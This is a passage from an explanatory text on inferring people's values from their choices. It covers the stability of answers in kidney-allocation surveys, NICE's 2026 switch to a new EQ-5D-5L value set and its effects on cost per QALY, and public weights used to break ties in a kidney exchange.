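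Accuracy also can't show whether a voter's weights have the right overall size, which determines how much she counts in an average. Analysts should therefore check the predicted probabilities too. When the model gives an option about a 90 per cent chance of being chosen, voters should choose it about 90 per cent of the time.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a test of whether any single set of scores could fit the votes. In a logit model, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C. The earlier vote on an ambulance station, a dialysis unit and a car park fails this test. The station got 52.9 per cent against the dialysis unit, and the dialysis unit got 97.0 per cent against the car park. The station should therefore have got about 97 per cent against the car park, but it got 61.7 per cent because the two groups of voters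 disagreed.

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, and found inconsistencies too large to be sampling error. Differences between users could explain them, but Xing focuses on voters' attention. A vote can split evenly because two options are about equally good, or because voters missed the difference between them. Suppose two treatments differ only in a rare but severe side effect, which appears in the last line of a long description. Voters who miss that line might split 50–50 and appear indifferent to the side effect.

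Xing proves that votes alone, however many there are, can't separate the value of the options, how closely voters consider each pair, and any habit of favouring one option. An experiment can help, in which the analyst highlights a side effect of one option to a random half of the voters. If that half votes differently from the rest, the rest were probably missing the side effect, although highlighting it might also lead some voters to overrate it.

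### Repeating the same question

A voter's response stability for a scenario is

(number of times she gave her more frequent answer) / (number of times she saw the scenario).

If a voter sees the same two patients ten times and picks patient A eight times, her stability is 80 per cent. The lowest possible stability is 50 per cent, but random answers score higher on average when there are few repeats. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average 66 per cent over six repeats and 59 per cent over twenty. An analyst who asks only twice and counts how many people switch will make the same behaviour look less consistent, because a voter with a stability of 86 per cent gives two different answers 24 per cent of the time.

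Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least 300 questions. Participants had up to ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, shown once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

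Stability was at least 99 per cent for pairs where nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney. It was 90 per cent for the one pair that clearly divided participants in the first study, and 86 to 88 per cent for the three such pairs in the second. People therefore departed from their usual answer on these divisive pairs 10 to 14 per cent of the time, based on the paper's tables, although its abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

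Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. Leaving out quick answers barely changed stability, whether the cut-off was three, six or nine seconds. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, a median of eight seconds rather than six. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since one pair with five differences had a stability of 99 per cent. Participants were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. That result partly follows from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from all the answers, including the inconsistent ones.

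Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs they didn't repeat, and found the same association. Their study was also much larger, with 1,410 people recruited for up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. Of these, 1,227 passed the attention checks and 404 completed at least three sessions. They described each patient by eight features and showed six of the pairs twice in every session.

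In two of the repeated pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal, and in the last two, four favoured each. Participants changed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, least often on the two one-against-seven pairs. Answers may well change more often in an ordinary web survey, because people who pass attention checks and come back for a third session are probably more careful than most.

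A random utility model allows for some instability in a voter's answers, but changing them more often than the model predicts is worrying. If her fitted utilities imply that she will pick patient A 95 per cent of the time and she does so only 80 per cent of the time, the model overstates the strength of her preference.

Random changes to answers in a pooled survey tend to reduce the apparent size of the majority without reversing it. If 60 per cent of voters prefer A and everyone votes against their preference 14 per cent of the time, A gets 57 per cent of the vote and the estimated utility gap falls from 0.41 to 0.29.

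### Comparing one session's model with another's

Repeated pairs cover only a few scenarios. To compare a voter's decisions more broadly, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. They defined model stability as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose Monday's and Wednesday's models agree on 80 per cent of pairs, and each picks the first patient half the time. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, so model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

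Boerstler and colleagues used the plain agreement rate. Models fitted to two sessions with the same person agreed on 80 to 85 per cent of pairs, only five to seven percentage points more than models of two different people. This small gap doesn't show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers, because the session models contained more estimation error. The researchers fitted each of them to about 60 answers, and each whole-person model to hundreds.

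To measure the error from fitting models to so few answers, the researchers simulated voters who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated voter still agreed on only 88 to 90 per cent of pairs. This error could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. The researchers took the rest as evidence that people change how they decide, but random noise around unchanged values would also produce it.

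Keswani and colleagues found stronger evidence of change. The further apart two sessions were, the less the sessions' models agreed. Constant noise wouldn't produce that decline, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They also split participants at the median on both kinds of stability. Of the 404, 147 had stable answers and stable models, 153 had neither, and the rest had only one. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random answer. But in three of the four sessions tested, errors for people unstable on both measures also became more frequent as the number of questions since the training session grew. This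 suggests that some of these people changed how they decided.

### Fatigue or a change of mind

A voter who chooses one patient on Monday and the other on Wednesday may be tired, or may have changed her mind after more thought. She may also find the two equally deserving, so that switching is consistent with her values. The analyst should ignore changes caused by fatigue and respect changes of mind, but both can produce the same recorded choices.

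Keswani and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked at how many features each participant's choices depended on. Participants with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They might have been taking a shortcut to save effort, in which case the health service should trust their early answers, or they might have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should trust the later ones.

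Participants whose answers and models were both unstable kept using many features, and the importance of each feature varied between sessions. The researchers reported a correlation of 0.74 between this variation and the session number. But their measure is a running total that can only go up, so the correlation doesn't show that these participants' preferences were moving in any particular direction. These participants also answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which fits carelessness better than reflection.

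The timing of the changes could help distinguish fatigue from reconsideration. Fatigue should build up during a session and fade before the next, while a considered change should last. An analyst can look for both patterns by repeating pairs within and between sessions. More directly, the analyst can show the voter her two answers and ask which she stands by and why. Accidental clicks are probably a minor cause. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm each choice, and people changed their answers on fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated pairs.

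### Asking voters what they value

At the end of the last session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to score and rank the eight features and describe their strategy. They compared these reports with each feature's importance in the fitted models. The scores matched worst for people with the most stable answers, who said that several features mattered but whose choices depended on only a few. The difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance, and the rankings and written descriptions showed no such pattern. A mismatch can occur even when the participant and the model are both right, because a feature used only to break ties can matter to someone but rarely decide a choice.

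Interviews can reveal how people combine the features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States while they chose between two kidney patients in each of three pairs. The researchers built one pair from features the participant had called relevant. The other two were pairs on which people in the earlier stability study had often changed their answers.

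Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear scales. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, so a parent of two had no stronger claim than a parent of one. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The importance of one feature could also depend on another. For example, one participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

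A linear model based on the differences between two patients misses all of this unless the analyst adds thresholds and interactions. Some of the rules that people described don't fit any utility function.

For instance, seven participants seemed to ignore small differences in features they cared about. Suppose a voter picks the patient who has waited longer, unless the waits differ by two years or less, in which case she picks the patient who would gain more years of life. Patient A has waited seven years and would gain ten, patient B has waited five and would gain twelve, and patient C has waited three and would gain fourteen. She picks B over A and C over B because the waits are close, but she picks A over C because A has waited four years longer. These choices form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

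In the interviews, people also gave different reasons for the same preference. Some favoured patients who had waited longest because their need was urgent, some because they had suffered longer on dialysis, and some because it was their turn. Survey answers from all of these people would imply a positive weight on waiting time, but they might disagree about how much it should count if a better form of dialysis removed most of the suffering.

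Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients.

People's accounts of their own decisions are also an imperfect standard. When the researchers described five strategies, many participants said that weighting the features and adding them up was closest to what they did, but they could give only relative weights. They also often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Still, the interviews revealed things that could not have been learned from predictive accuracy alone, since the two-stage models built to follow people's decision steps predicted choices hardly better than a weighted sum did.

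### Changing the format and the order

If two ways of asking produce the same scores, the scores are less likely to be an accident of the wording. The analyst should compare the trade-offs that the two sets of scores imply, not just how well the scores correlate. The two formats often disagree, as in the earlier results on equal treatment for women and men and on the Cape Town disability weights. The test doesn't show which format is right, so when they disagree the health service shouldn't rely on any conclusion that depends on the format.

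If voters tend to pick the first option and programme A always comes first, A's score will be too high. The log-odds test can't detect this, because a constant bonus for A fits a logit model perfectly. Showing the options in random order prevents the bonus from favouring any one programme.

The order of the questions is harder to deal with. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people with stable answers used fewer features in later sessions, so the weights depend partly on how many questions a voter has already answered. An analyst can randomise the order and fit separate models to the first and second halves of the survey. If the ratios between the weights differ between the halves, the survey is probably too long or voters are learning how to answer from the early questions.

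Surveys that base each question on earlier answers are more vulnerable to this problem. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated voters whose preferences changed after the first few questions. With few features, a Bayesian version of adaptive questioning recovered quickly and still beat random questions. When there were many features and preferences changed drastically, adaptive questioning did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because it kept building on answers that no longer applied.

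Attention checks can go into the survey itself. *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* describes a survey with a practice question, a repeated question and a dominance question, in which one option is better in every respect. These take little time, but one repeated question gives only a rough measure of the group's consistency and can't distinguish a careless respondent from one who found that choice difficult.

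### Choices with real consequences

People lose nothing by giving a wrong answer in a survey. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and measure it by comparing results from hypothetical choices with results from more realistic ones. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that made this comparison. Health studies often found negligible bias, consumer and transport studies usually found significant bias, and environmental studies gave mixed results. Many studies found bias in how much people would pay in total, or in whether they would accept an offer, but not in the rates at which they traded one feature for another.

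If voters overstate what they would pay, some of the health service's numbers will be wrong but others won't be affected. In the earlier example with a yearly tax, averting a year of blindness was worth 0.25 of a year of life, and each voter would pay £13 a year to save a hundred people from death. If voters would really pay only half of what they said, the £13 becomes £6.50 but the 0.25 doesn't change.

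Estimates of the overstatement vary widely. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covers 50 papers and reports that stated payments averaged 3.2 times actual ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 87 studies and reports a ratio of about 2. Both deal largely with surveys that ask people directly what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and found a ratio of only about 1.2. They also found more overstatement with indirect methods, which include choice experiments, than with direct questions. Some other reviews found the opposite, so analysts can't assume that asking people to choose between options removes the bias.

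The bias may be larger when a choice has a moral side. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overstated their willingness to pay for a wildlife campaign but not for a voucher. One explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and a hypothetical donation lets them do so for free. Answers to a hypothetical question about a tax that saves lives could be inflated for the same reason.

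*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from choice experiments with what people did, mostly in real health care. It found 14 studies and pooled ten of them. The models correctly identified 89 per cent of the people who took up a service such as a vaccination, but only 52 per cent of those who didn't. If 20 people in 100 would take up a new service, a model with these error rates would predict that 56 would.

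A high rate of correct predictions can be misleading. In one of the pooled studies, on bowel cancer screening in the Netherlands, the model predicted 90 per cent of decisions correctly. But 520 of the 568 people took part in screening, so predicting that everyone would do so would have been right 92 per cent of the time.

None of the 14 studies tested whether trade-off rates match real behaviour, which is what the health service most needs to know. In the closest evidence available, a model predicted that 53.6 per cent of Dutch cataract patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but 34.4 per cent did. For breast cancer surgery, the figures were 58.5 and 21.7 per cent, and most patients went to hospitals nearby. The survey may have overstated how much people value quality relative to distance, though habit or a doctor's referral could also explain the difference.

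A Welsh study is closest to the service's situation, because its participants were decision makers who appraise new medicines for public use. Models of their survey answers correctly predicted 64 per cent of the actual decisions, whether or not the survey forced them to choose.

Members of the public never choose between preventing 400 deaths and preventing 1,000 cases of blindness, so the service has no behaviour to compare their answers with. It can instead give the answers real consequences, by promising to act on the result of one randomly chosen scenario or by telling voters truthfully how it will use the survey. Haghani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people will answer truthfully about public goods if they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

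In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues discuss other remedies for hypothetical bias. Researchers can warn people that survey respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, remind them of their budget, ask them to swear to answer honestly, or give them time to think. They can also ask people afterwards how certain they were and adjust for it. The evidence suggests that these methods reduce the bias overall, though results vary somewhat. But most tests of the bias used partly binding choices as their benchmark for real behavior, and only seven studies observed people going about their normal lives.

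### Checklist

| Test | Result that should worry the analyst | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict answers left out of the fitting | Accuracy no better than another voter's model would give, or 90 per cent predictions that are right much less often | Add thresholds or interactions, or increase the penalty on large weights |
| Add up log-odds across three alternatives | A mismatch too large to be sampling error | Look for groups with different values and for features that voters miss |
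| Include a dominance question | Many voters choose the worse option | Simplify the descriptions and add a practice question |
| Repeat scenarios | Voters change their answers more often than the model predicts, or change them on easy pairs | Repeat the hard scenarios and allow "undecided" |
| Compare models from different sessions | Agreement falls as the time between sessions grows | Show voters their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by |
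| Ask voters what they value | They name features with almost no weight, or describe rules that the model can't represent | Interview some voters before choosing the form of the model |
| Change the question format | Trade-offs change substantially or two programmes swap places | Publish both results and rely only on conclusions that hold in both |
| Randomise the order and compare the two halves of the survey | The ratios between weights differ | Shorten the survey or spread it over several days |
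| Compare with real choices | Predicted uptake or payment is much too high | Adjust the model to real data and make the survey's consequences real |

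## Use in health policy

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which medicines to fund. For more than two decades its advice relied on a utility function for states of health that researchers had fitted to interviews with the British public in 1993. In August 2026 NICE replaced it with one fitted to interviews from 2023. The new function makes cancer drugs look like better value and many treatments for chronic illness look like worse value.

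### From a questionnaire to a cost per QALY

EQ-5D is a questionnaire that asks patients about five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, has three levels of severity for each dimension, which gives 243 possible health states. A version from 2009 has five levels and 3,125 states.

A value set is a utility function for these states. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0, the reverse of a disability weight, and states worse than being dead have negative scores. In the 1993 value set, a state's utility is 1 minus deductions for its problems. A patient with moderate pain and some problems with her usual activities loses 0.081 for being in less than full health, 0.036 for the problems with activities and 0.123 for the pain, so her utility is 0.760. If her pain becomes extreme, the deduction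 for pain rises to 0.386. She also loses 0.269, which applies once to anyone with an extreme problem on any dimension, and her utility drops to 0.228.

Multiplying utility by time gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at a utility of 0.760 are worth 7.6 QALYs. A treatment that reduced this patient's pain from extreme to moderate for ten years would gain her 10 × (0.760 − 0.228) = 5.3 QALYs.

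NICE then divides a treatment's extra cost, compared with existing care, by the extra QALYs to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or cost per QALY. If the pain treatment costs £133,000 more than existing care, its cost per QALY is £25,000. That is the bottom of NICE's current threshold range for medicines, £25,000 to £35,000. NICE will normally turn down a treatment that costs more per QALY than the top of the range unless it has some special claim.

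NICE gives more weight to health gains for patients with severe conditions. It multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if patients with the condition stand to lose at least 12 QALYs over their remaining lives, and by 1.7 if they stand to lose at least 18. Patients can also qualify for extra weight if they stand to lose a large enough proportion of the QALYs they would otherwise have had.

Only the value set comes from the public's answers. The government chose the threshold, which was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026. NICE (2026) defends this in its annual report, arguing that the government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends.

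### Trading years of life for health

The 1993 value set and both of its proposed successors use the time trade-off, which compares life in a given state of health with a shorter life in full health. In the current version, the life in the given state lasts ten years, and a respondent who finds seven years in full health equally good gives that state a utility of 7/10 = 0.7.

This doesn't work for a state that the respondent considers worse than being dead, because she would rather die immediately than live in it for ten years. For these states, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years of illness. Suppose she thinks this 20-year life is as good as four years in full health. Then 10 + 10v = 4, where v is the utility of the state, so v = −0.6. If she gives up all the healthy years, v is −1, the lowest value possible in this task. Health economists call the combination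 of this task and the original one the composite time trade-off.

Each answer is a number on a scale with a zero and a unit, so analysts can average the answers directly. If a minority finds some state unbearable, its answers lower the average in proportion to how bad they say it is, at least for values down to −1. A pooled logit model of votes would lose much of that information. But averaging assumes that the gap between death and full health is equally large for everyone. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) cites recent critics who question whether such answers can support this kind of comparison between people.

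In a discrete choice task, people compare two health states. Their answers therefore give values only on what *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets* calls a latent scale, which still needs anchoring.

A hybrid model combines time trade-off answers with choices by assuming that a single list of deductions explains both. Each time trade-off answer should equal the state's utility plus some error, and the log-odds of each choice should equal the difference in utility times an unknown multiplier. A computer finds the deductions and multiplier that make all the answers together most probable. The trade-offs supply the unit, and the choices add information about which problems are worse. If the two tasks disagree about that, as they did in the Cape Town survey of disability weights, the model produces a compromise that may fit neither set of answers.

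### The England value set that NICE rejected

*Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) used a hybrid model to produce the first value set for the five-level questionnaire in England. The data came from interviews with 996 people, who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices. The model had 20 deductions, one for each of the four levels of problem on each of the five dimensions. In the new value set, 5.1 per cent of states were valued as worse than being dead, and the worst state had a value of −0.285. In the 1993 value set, more than a third of states were valued as worse than being dead, and the worst had a value of −0.594.

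The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review, which criticised both the data and the model. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) lists these and other published criticisms. Many time trade-off answers were at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, the easiest values to reach in the interview, and some respondents gave a higher value to a worse state. Interviewers often failed to follow the protocol, and respondents seldom used the task for states worse than being dead. Critics also objected to how the hybrid model combined the two kinds of data, and to its assumption that a respondent who answered 1 might have wanted to give a higher value.

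Devlin and colleagues published a defence of their methods. NICE warned in *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* that a value set that misrepresented the public could lead to bad decisions about public money, but that a new study would be slow and expensive. It eventually recommended a new study. In the meantime, it told companies to keep using the 1993 values, with a statistical mapping to convert answers from the five-level questionnaire.

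The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation where Devlin worked at the time of the England study, disagreed, arguing that NICE had failed to give its reviewers a clear purpose. OHE said that academics asked to look for shortcomings will always find some, and that there is no perfect value set against which to compare a new one. The objection is reasonable, because the value set that NICE kept also had faults. The 1993 interviews used different procedures for states better and worse than being dead, which makes positive and negative values hard to compare.

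A comparison with the later UK value set gives some idea of how much the criticisms mattered. Cheng and colleagues applied both five-level value sets to the answers of 7,169 adults in the Health Survey for England. The average was 0.885 with the England values and 0.891 with the UK ones, but among people who rated their own health as very bad, it was 0.313 with the England values and 0.243 with the UK ones. This difference is in the direction the critics would expect, because the England values would be too high for severe states if respondents had underused the task for states worse than being dead. It could also come from the hybrid model.

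### What the 1,200 respondents did

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) dropped discrete choice and used only the composite time trade-off, largely because of the criticisms of the hybrid model. It reports 1,200 interviews with adults from all four nations of the UK, held between January and September 2023, with 1,102 on Zoom and 98 in person. The sample was representative of the public by age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group.

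According to the protocol by Rowen and colleagues, each interview went as follows.

1. The respondent described her own health using the questionnaire.
2. She practised the time trade-off on life in a wheelchair, on a state better or worse than that, and on three EQ-5D states.
3. She valued ten states, including the worst possible one.
4. She saw the ten states in the order that her answers implied, and marked any whose values she would reconsider.

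The researchers left the marked answers out of the analysis and did not ask for new ones. They also checked for signs of poor interviewing, such as spending less than five minutes on the ten states. If at least 40 per cent of an interviewer's interviews had such problems, the protocol was to retrain the interviewer and discard their data.

The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 states, so the values of the other 97 per cent come entirely from a random-effects Tobit model. "Random effects" means that the model allows for some respondents giving higher values than others across all states. "Tobit" means that it treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because the interview can't record anything lower. The protocol ruled out basing the value set on a model in which people differ in how much each dimension matters to them, so the value set describes an average respondent.

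Some criticisms of the England study also apply to this one. It valued only slightly more states than the 86 in the England study, and no formal calculation showed that 1,200 people were enough. Rowen and colleagues defend both decisions partly by pointing to successful studies in other countries that used similar designs. The main improvements are better quality control and a simpler model.

The new values give more relative importance to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the 1993 values did. They give less to mobility and self-care, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, while pain is still the biggest concern. In the evidence document for its public consultation, NICE (2026) calls the new set a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. British attitudes may well have changed in 30 years, particularly towards mental health. But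 the questionnaire, the interview and the statistical model changed too, and no one can separate their effects from those of a change in what people value.

### Why some treatments gain and others lose

Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, tested how the new values would have affected 39 past decisions from 37 NICE appraisals. They took the economic models behind those decisions and changed only the utilities, replacing them with the new values. They used a survey of about 50,000 people who had completed both versions of the questionnaire to predict how patients would have answered the newer one.

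| Treatments | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other conditions, no effect on length of life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | Rose in 7, fell in 4 | Fell in 7, rose in 4 |

Every cancer treatment did better under the new values, and every treatment that improved only quality of life did worse. This is because the new values are higher for almost all of the patients' health states, with the largest increases for the most severe states.

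Suppose a new value set raises the value of a health state from 0.72 to 0.81. A cancer drug gives patients two more years of life in that state. Without the drug they would be dead during those years, and death counts as 0 in both value sets. The gain per patient therefore rises from 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 QALYs to 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, an increase of 12.5 per cent.

A skin treatment moves patients from the severe state to the milder one for ten years but doesn't lengthen their lives, so its gain depends on the gap between the two states' values. Because the severe state's value rose more than the milder one's, the gap shrinks from 0.24 to 0.15, and the gain falls by 37.5 per cent, from 2.4 QALYs to 1.5.

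| | Extra cost | Cost per QALY, old values | Cost per QALY, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug | £54,000 | £37,500 | £33,300 |
| Skin treatment | £60,000 | £25,000 | £40,000 |

With the old values, the skin treatment is within NICE's range and the cancer drug is above it. With the new values, they swap places.

This trade-off is unavoidable because the scale is anchored with death at 0 and full health at 1. Raising a state's value by 0.1 adds 0.1 per year to the value of keeping someone alive in that state and subtracts 0.1 per year from the value of curing them. A treatment that does both can gain or lose value overall, which is why the third group in the study had mixed results.

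The extra deduction for extreme problems helps explain why the old values were so low. It applies to 211 of the 243 states in the three-level questionnaire, and 210 of those have values below 0.5. The average value across all possible states is 0.137 in the old set and 0.322 in the new one. The worst states have almost the same value in both (−0.594 and −0.567), so the change doesn't show at the ends of the two scales.

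The direction of these effects follows from the value sets, so it probably applies well beyond the 39 decisions. The size is less certain, especially for treatments that improve only quality of life. The 11 decisions in that group covered nine conditions, including migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, but no mental illness. OHE suggests that mental health treatments may benefit from the greater weight on anxiety and depression. The same change in health can count as an improvement in one value set and a deterioration in the other. Biz and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent all of NICE's appraisals, so the results can't show what the change will cost the NHS overall.

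### Who may lose

NICE consulted on the new values from 15 April to 13 May 2026. Its evidence document reports that 56 per cent of recent appraisals of medicines were for cancer, and about 20 per cent were for non-cancer treatments that didn't extend life. NICE acknowledges that the new values may disadvantage these non-cancer treatments.

NICE's *Modular update* (2026), an assessment of the effects on equality, identifies 39 past appraisals of treatments of this kind, for conditions including multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Parkinson's disease and ulcerative colitis. Many people with such conditions count as disabled under the Equality Act 2010, and NICE accepts that the change is likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on them. Cancer also counts as a disability under the Act, so some disabled people will gain, as will people with conditions whose treatments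 extend life, such as pulmonary fibrosis.

Some treatments may also lose part of the extra weight they get for severity. In a separate analysis of 57 decisions, the new values lowered that weight from 1.7 to 1.2 in two decisions, one on spinal muscular atrophy in children and the other on advanced bowel cancer in adults. This drop reduces the weighted QALY gain by 29 per cent, on top of any change in the unweighted QALYs.

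NICE's main defence is that the new values measure health benefits more accurately for everyone. It also promised to brief its committees on who might lose, and to remind them that they can already accept a higher cost per QALY for treatments that reduce health inequalities, and can use another questionnaire if there is evidence that EQ-5D works badly for a condition.

NICE also doesn't expect much effect on patients' access to treatments that improve only quality of life. Most such treatments in the study added very few QALYs, so a small price cut could greatly reduce their cost per QALY. NICE says confidential commercial data support this view, but outsiders can't check the data.

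The argument works better for some treatments than others. To keep the cost per QALY of the skin treatment in the example at £25,000, its extra cost would have to fall by the same proportion as its QALYs, from £60,000 to £37,500. If the treatment also saves the NHS a lot of money elsewhere, or replaces another expensive drug, its extra cost is much smaller than its price, and a modest price cut might be enough. Otherwise the manufacturer would have to cut the price by more than a third. A treatment that was already far below the threshold might not need a price cut.

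The higher threshold offsets part of the loss for quality-of-life treatments. It rose by 25 per cent at the bottom of the range and 17 per cent at the top, while the median cost per QALY of these treatments in the study rose by 59 per cent. The threshold also rose for cancer drugs, which had no loss to offset. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports early industry estimates of the threshold's benefits, but these don't cover the effect of the new values.

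### The decision to adopt

NICE adopted the UK value set on 27 August 2026 in an interim methods statement. Cheng and colleagues report that the statement takes precedence over NICE's existing manuals and covers all standard analyses for adults. Their November 2026 paper still describes the new values as the ones in use. The consultation document had proposed applying them only to evaluations that started after the change and not reopening old recommendations just because the values were different. Under that plan, patients would keep access to treatments NICE has already approved, but NICE could reject a similar new treatment.

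The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry responded the next day. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) describes the association's own review of 71 past appraisals, which found the same pattern as NICE's research. The review also found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them. The association wants NICE to monitor the effects closely and take further measures if the new values keep medicines from patients. Its members have an interest in higher prices, but they also sell many of the cancer drugs that stand to benefit from the new values.

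The change may also conflict with what the public wants the NHS to do, because the new values shift QALYs towards extending life and away from improving its quality. Time trade-off questions are about respondents' own lives. OHE points out that when researchers instead ask how the NHS should treat people near the end of life, many respondents favour improving quality of life over extending it.

NICE could reflect these views about the NHS in the severity weights. According to its *Questions from the public* (2026), NICE has worked with the Department of Health and Social Care to commission a larger survey of public preferences that could inform those weights. A treatment's score might then combine two inferred functions, one from respondents who valued states of health for themselves and one from a different group who decided whose QALYs should count for more.

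## Use in allocating scarce goods and in automated decisions

A NICE committee sees a treatment's cost per QALY and then makes its own decision. Software can also apply an inferred utility function directly, in many cases that no committee will discuss. The damage a bad function can do then depends on whether it is used to break ties, to recommend an option to a person, or to make the decision.

| | Kidney exchange | Food donation | Language models |
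|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Breaks ties | Recommends | Decides which answers training rewards |
| Voters | 289 online workers | 23 stakeholders | Raters who compare answers |
| Fitted function | One score for each of eight types of patient | A separate probit model for each stakeholder | A neural network that scores any answer |
| In use | No, simulation only | No, but a related tool is | Yes |

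### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give one but isn't a biological match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Often several sets tie. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with only one of the other two, and standard software chooses between them arbitrarily.

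Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to break these ties. They first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients should and should not count. The most popular were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

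Another 289 workers then compared eight types of patient. Each type was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Every worker judged all 28 pairs, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 choices. The fitted strengths ranged from 1 for a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank to 0.003 for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission.

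The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches the solutions that reach this number for the one whose patients have the highest total strength. A preferred patient can take someone else's place, but this never reduces the number of transplants in that round.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the software used the strengths. Every type of patient had roughly that chance without the strengths, but using them only to break ties made the software match the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both.

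Noothigattu and colleagues objected that the method treats these strengths, which only describe how people choose, as measures of social benefit. Freedman and colleagues made the same point about their own results. Their second-ranked type, a 30-year-old who rarely drank but had skin cancer in remission, has a strength of 0.236. If the strengths measured benefit, one patient of the top type would take priority over four patients of this type (4 × 0.236 = 0.94). Voters never chose between different numbers of patients, so none of them endorsed that priority. Freedman and colleagues gave this as their reason for using the strengths only to break ties.

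The scale could matter even there. Suppose the software can save either one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, or two of the second-ranked type. The first option has the higher sum of strengths (1.003 against 0.473), but the second has the higher sum of their logarithms, which are the utilities in a logit model (−2.9 against −5.9). To see how often this kind of conflict affects the outcome, Freedman and colleagues replaced the strengths with scores that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and found that each type's chance of a match barely changed.

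In these simulations, the exchange needed only a ranking from its voters. That makes the method less vulnerable to the objection about scale. But it still depends on a ranking by online workers who had no medical advice, and people sometimes reverse their judgements about kidney patients when asked again.

Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights. Weights for a real exchange would have to cover more than two ages, and patients, donors and surgeons would need a say in them. But committees already set weights that give some patients priority in real exchanges, often by an opaque process. Inferred weights would at least come with a record of who was asked and what they chose.

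### Recommending who gets donated food

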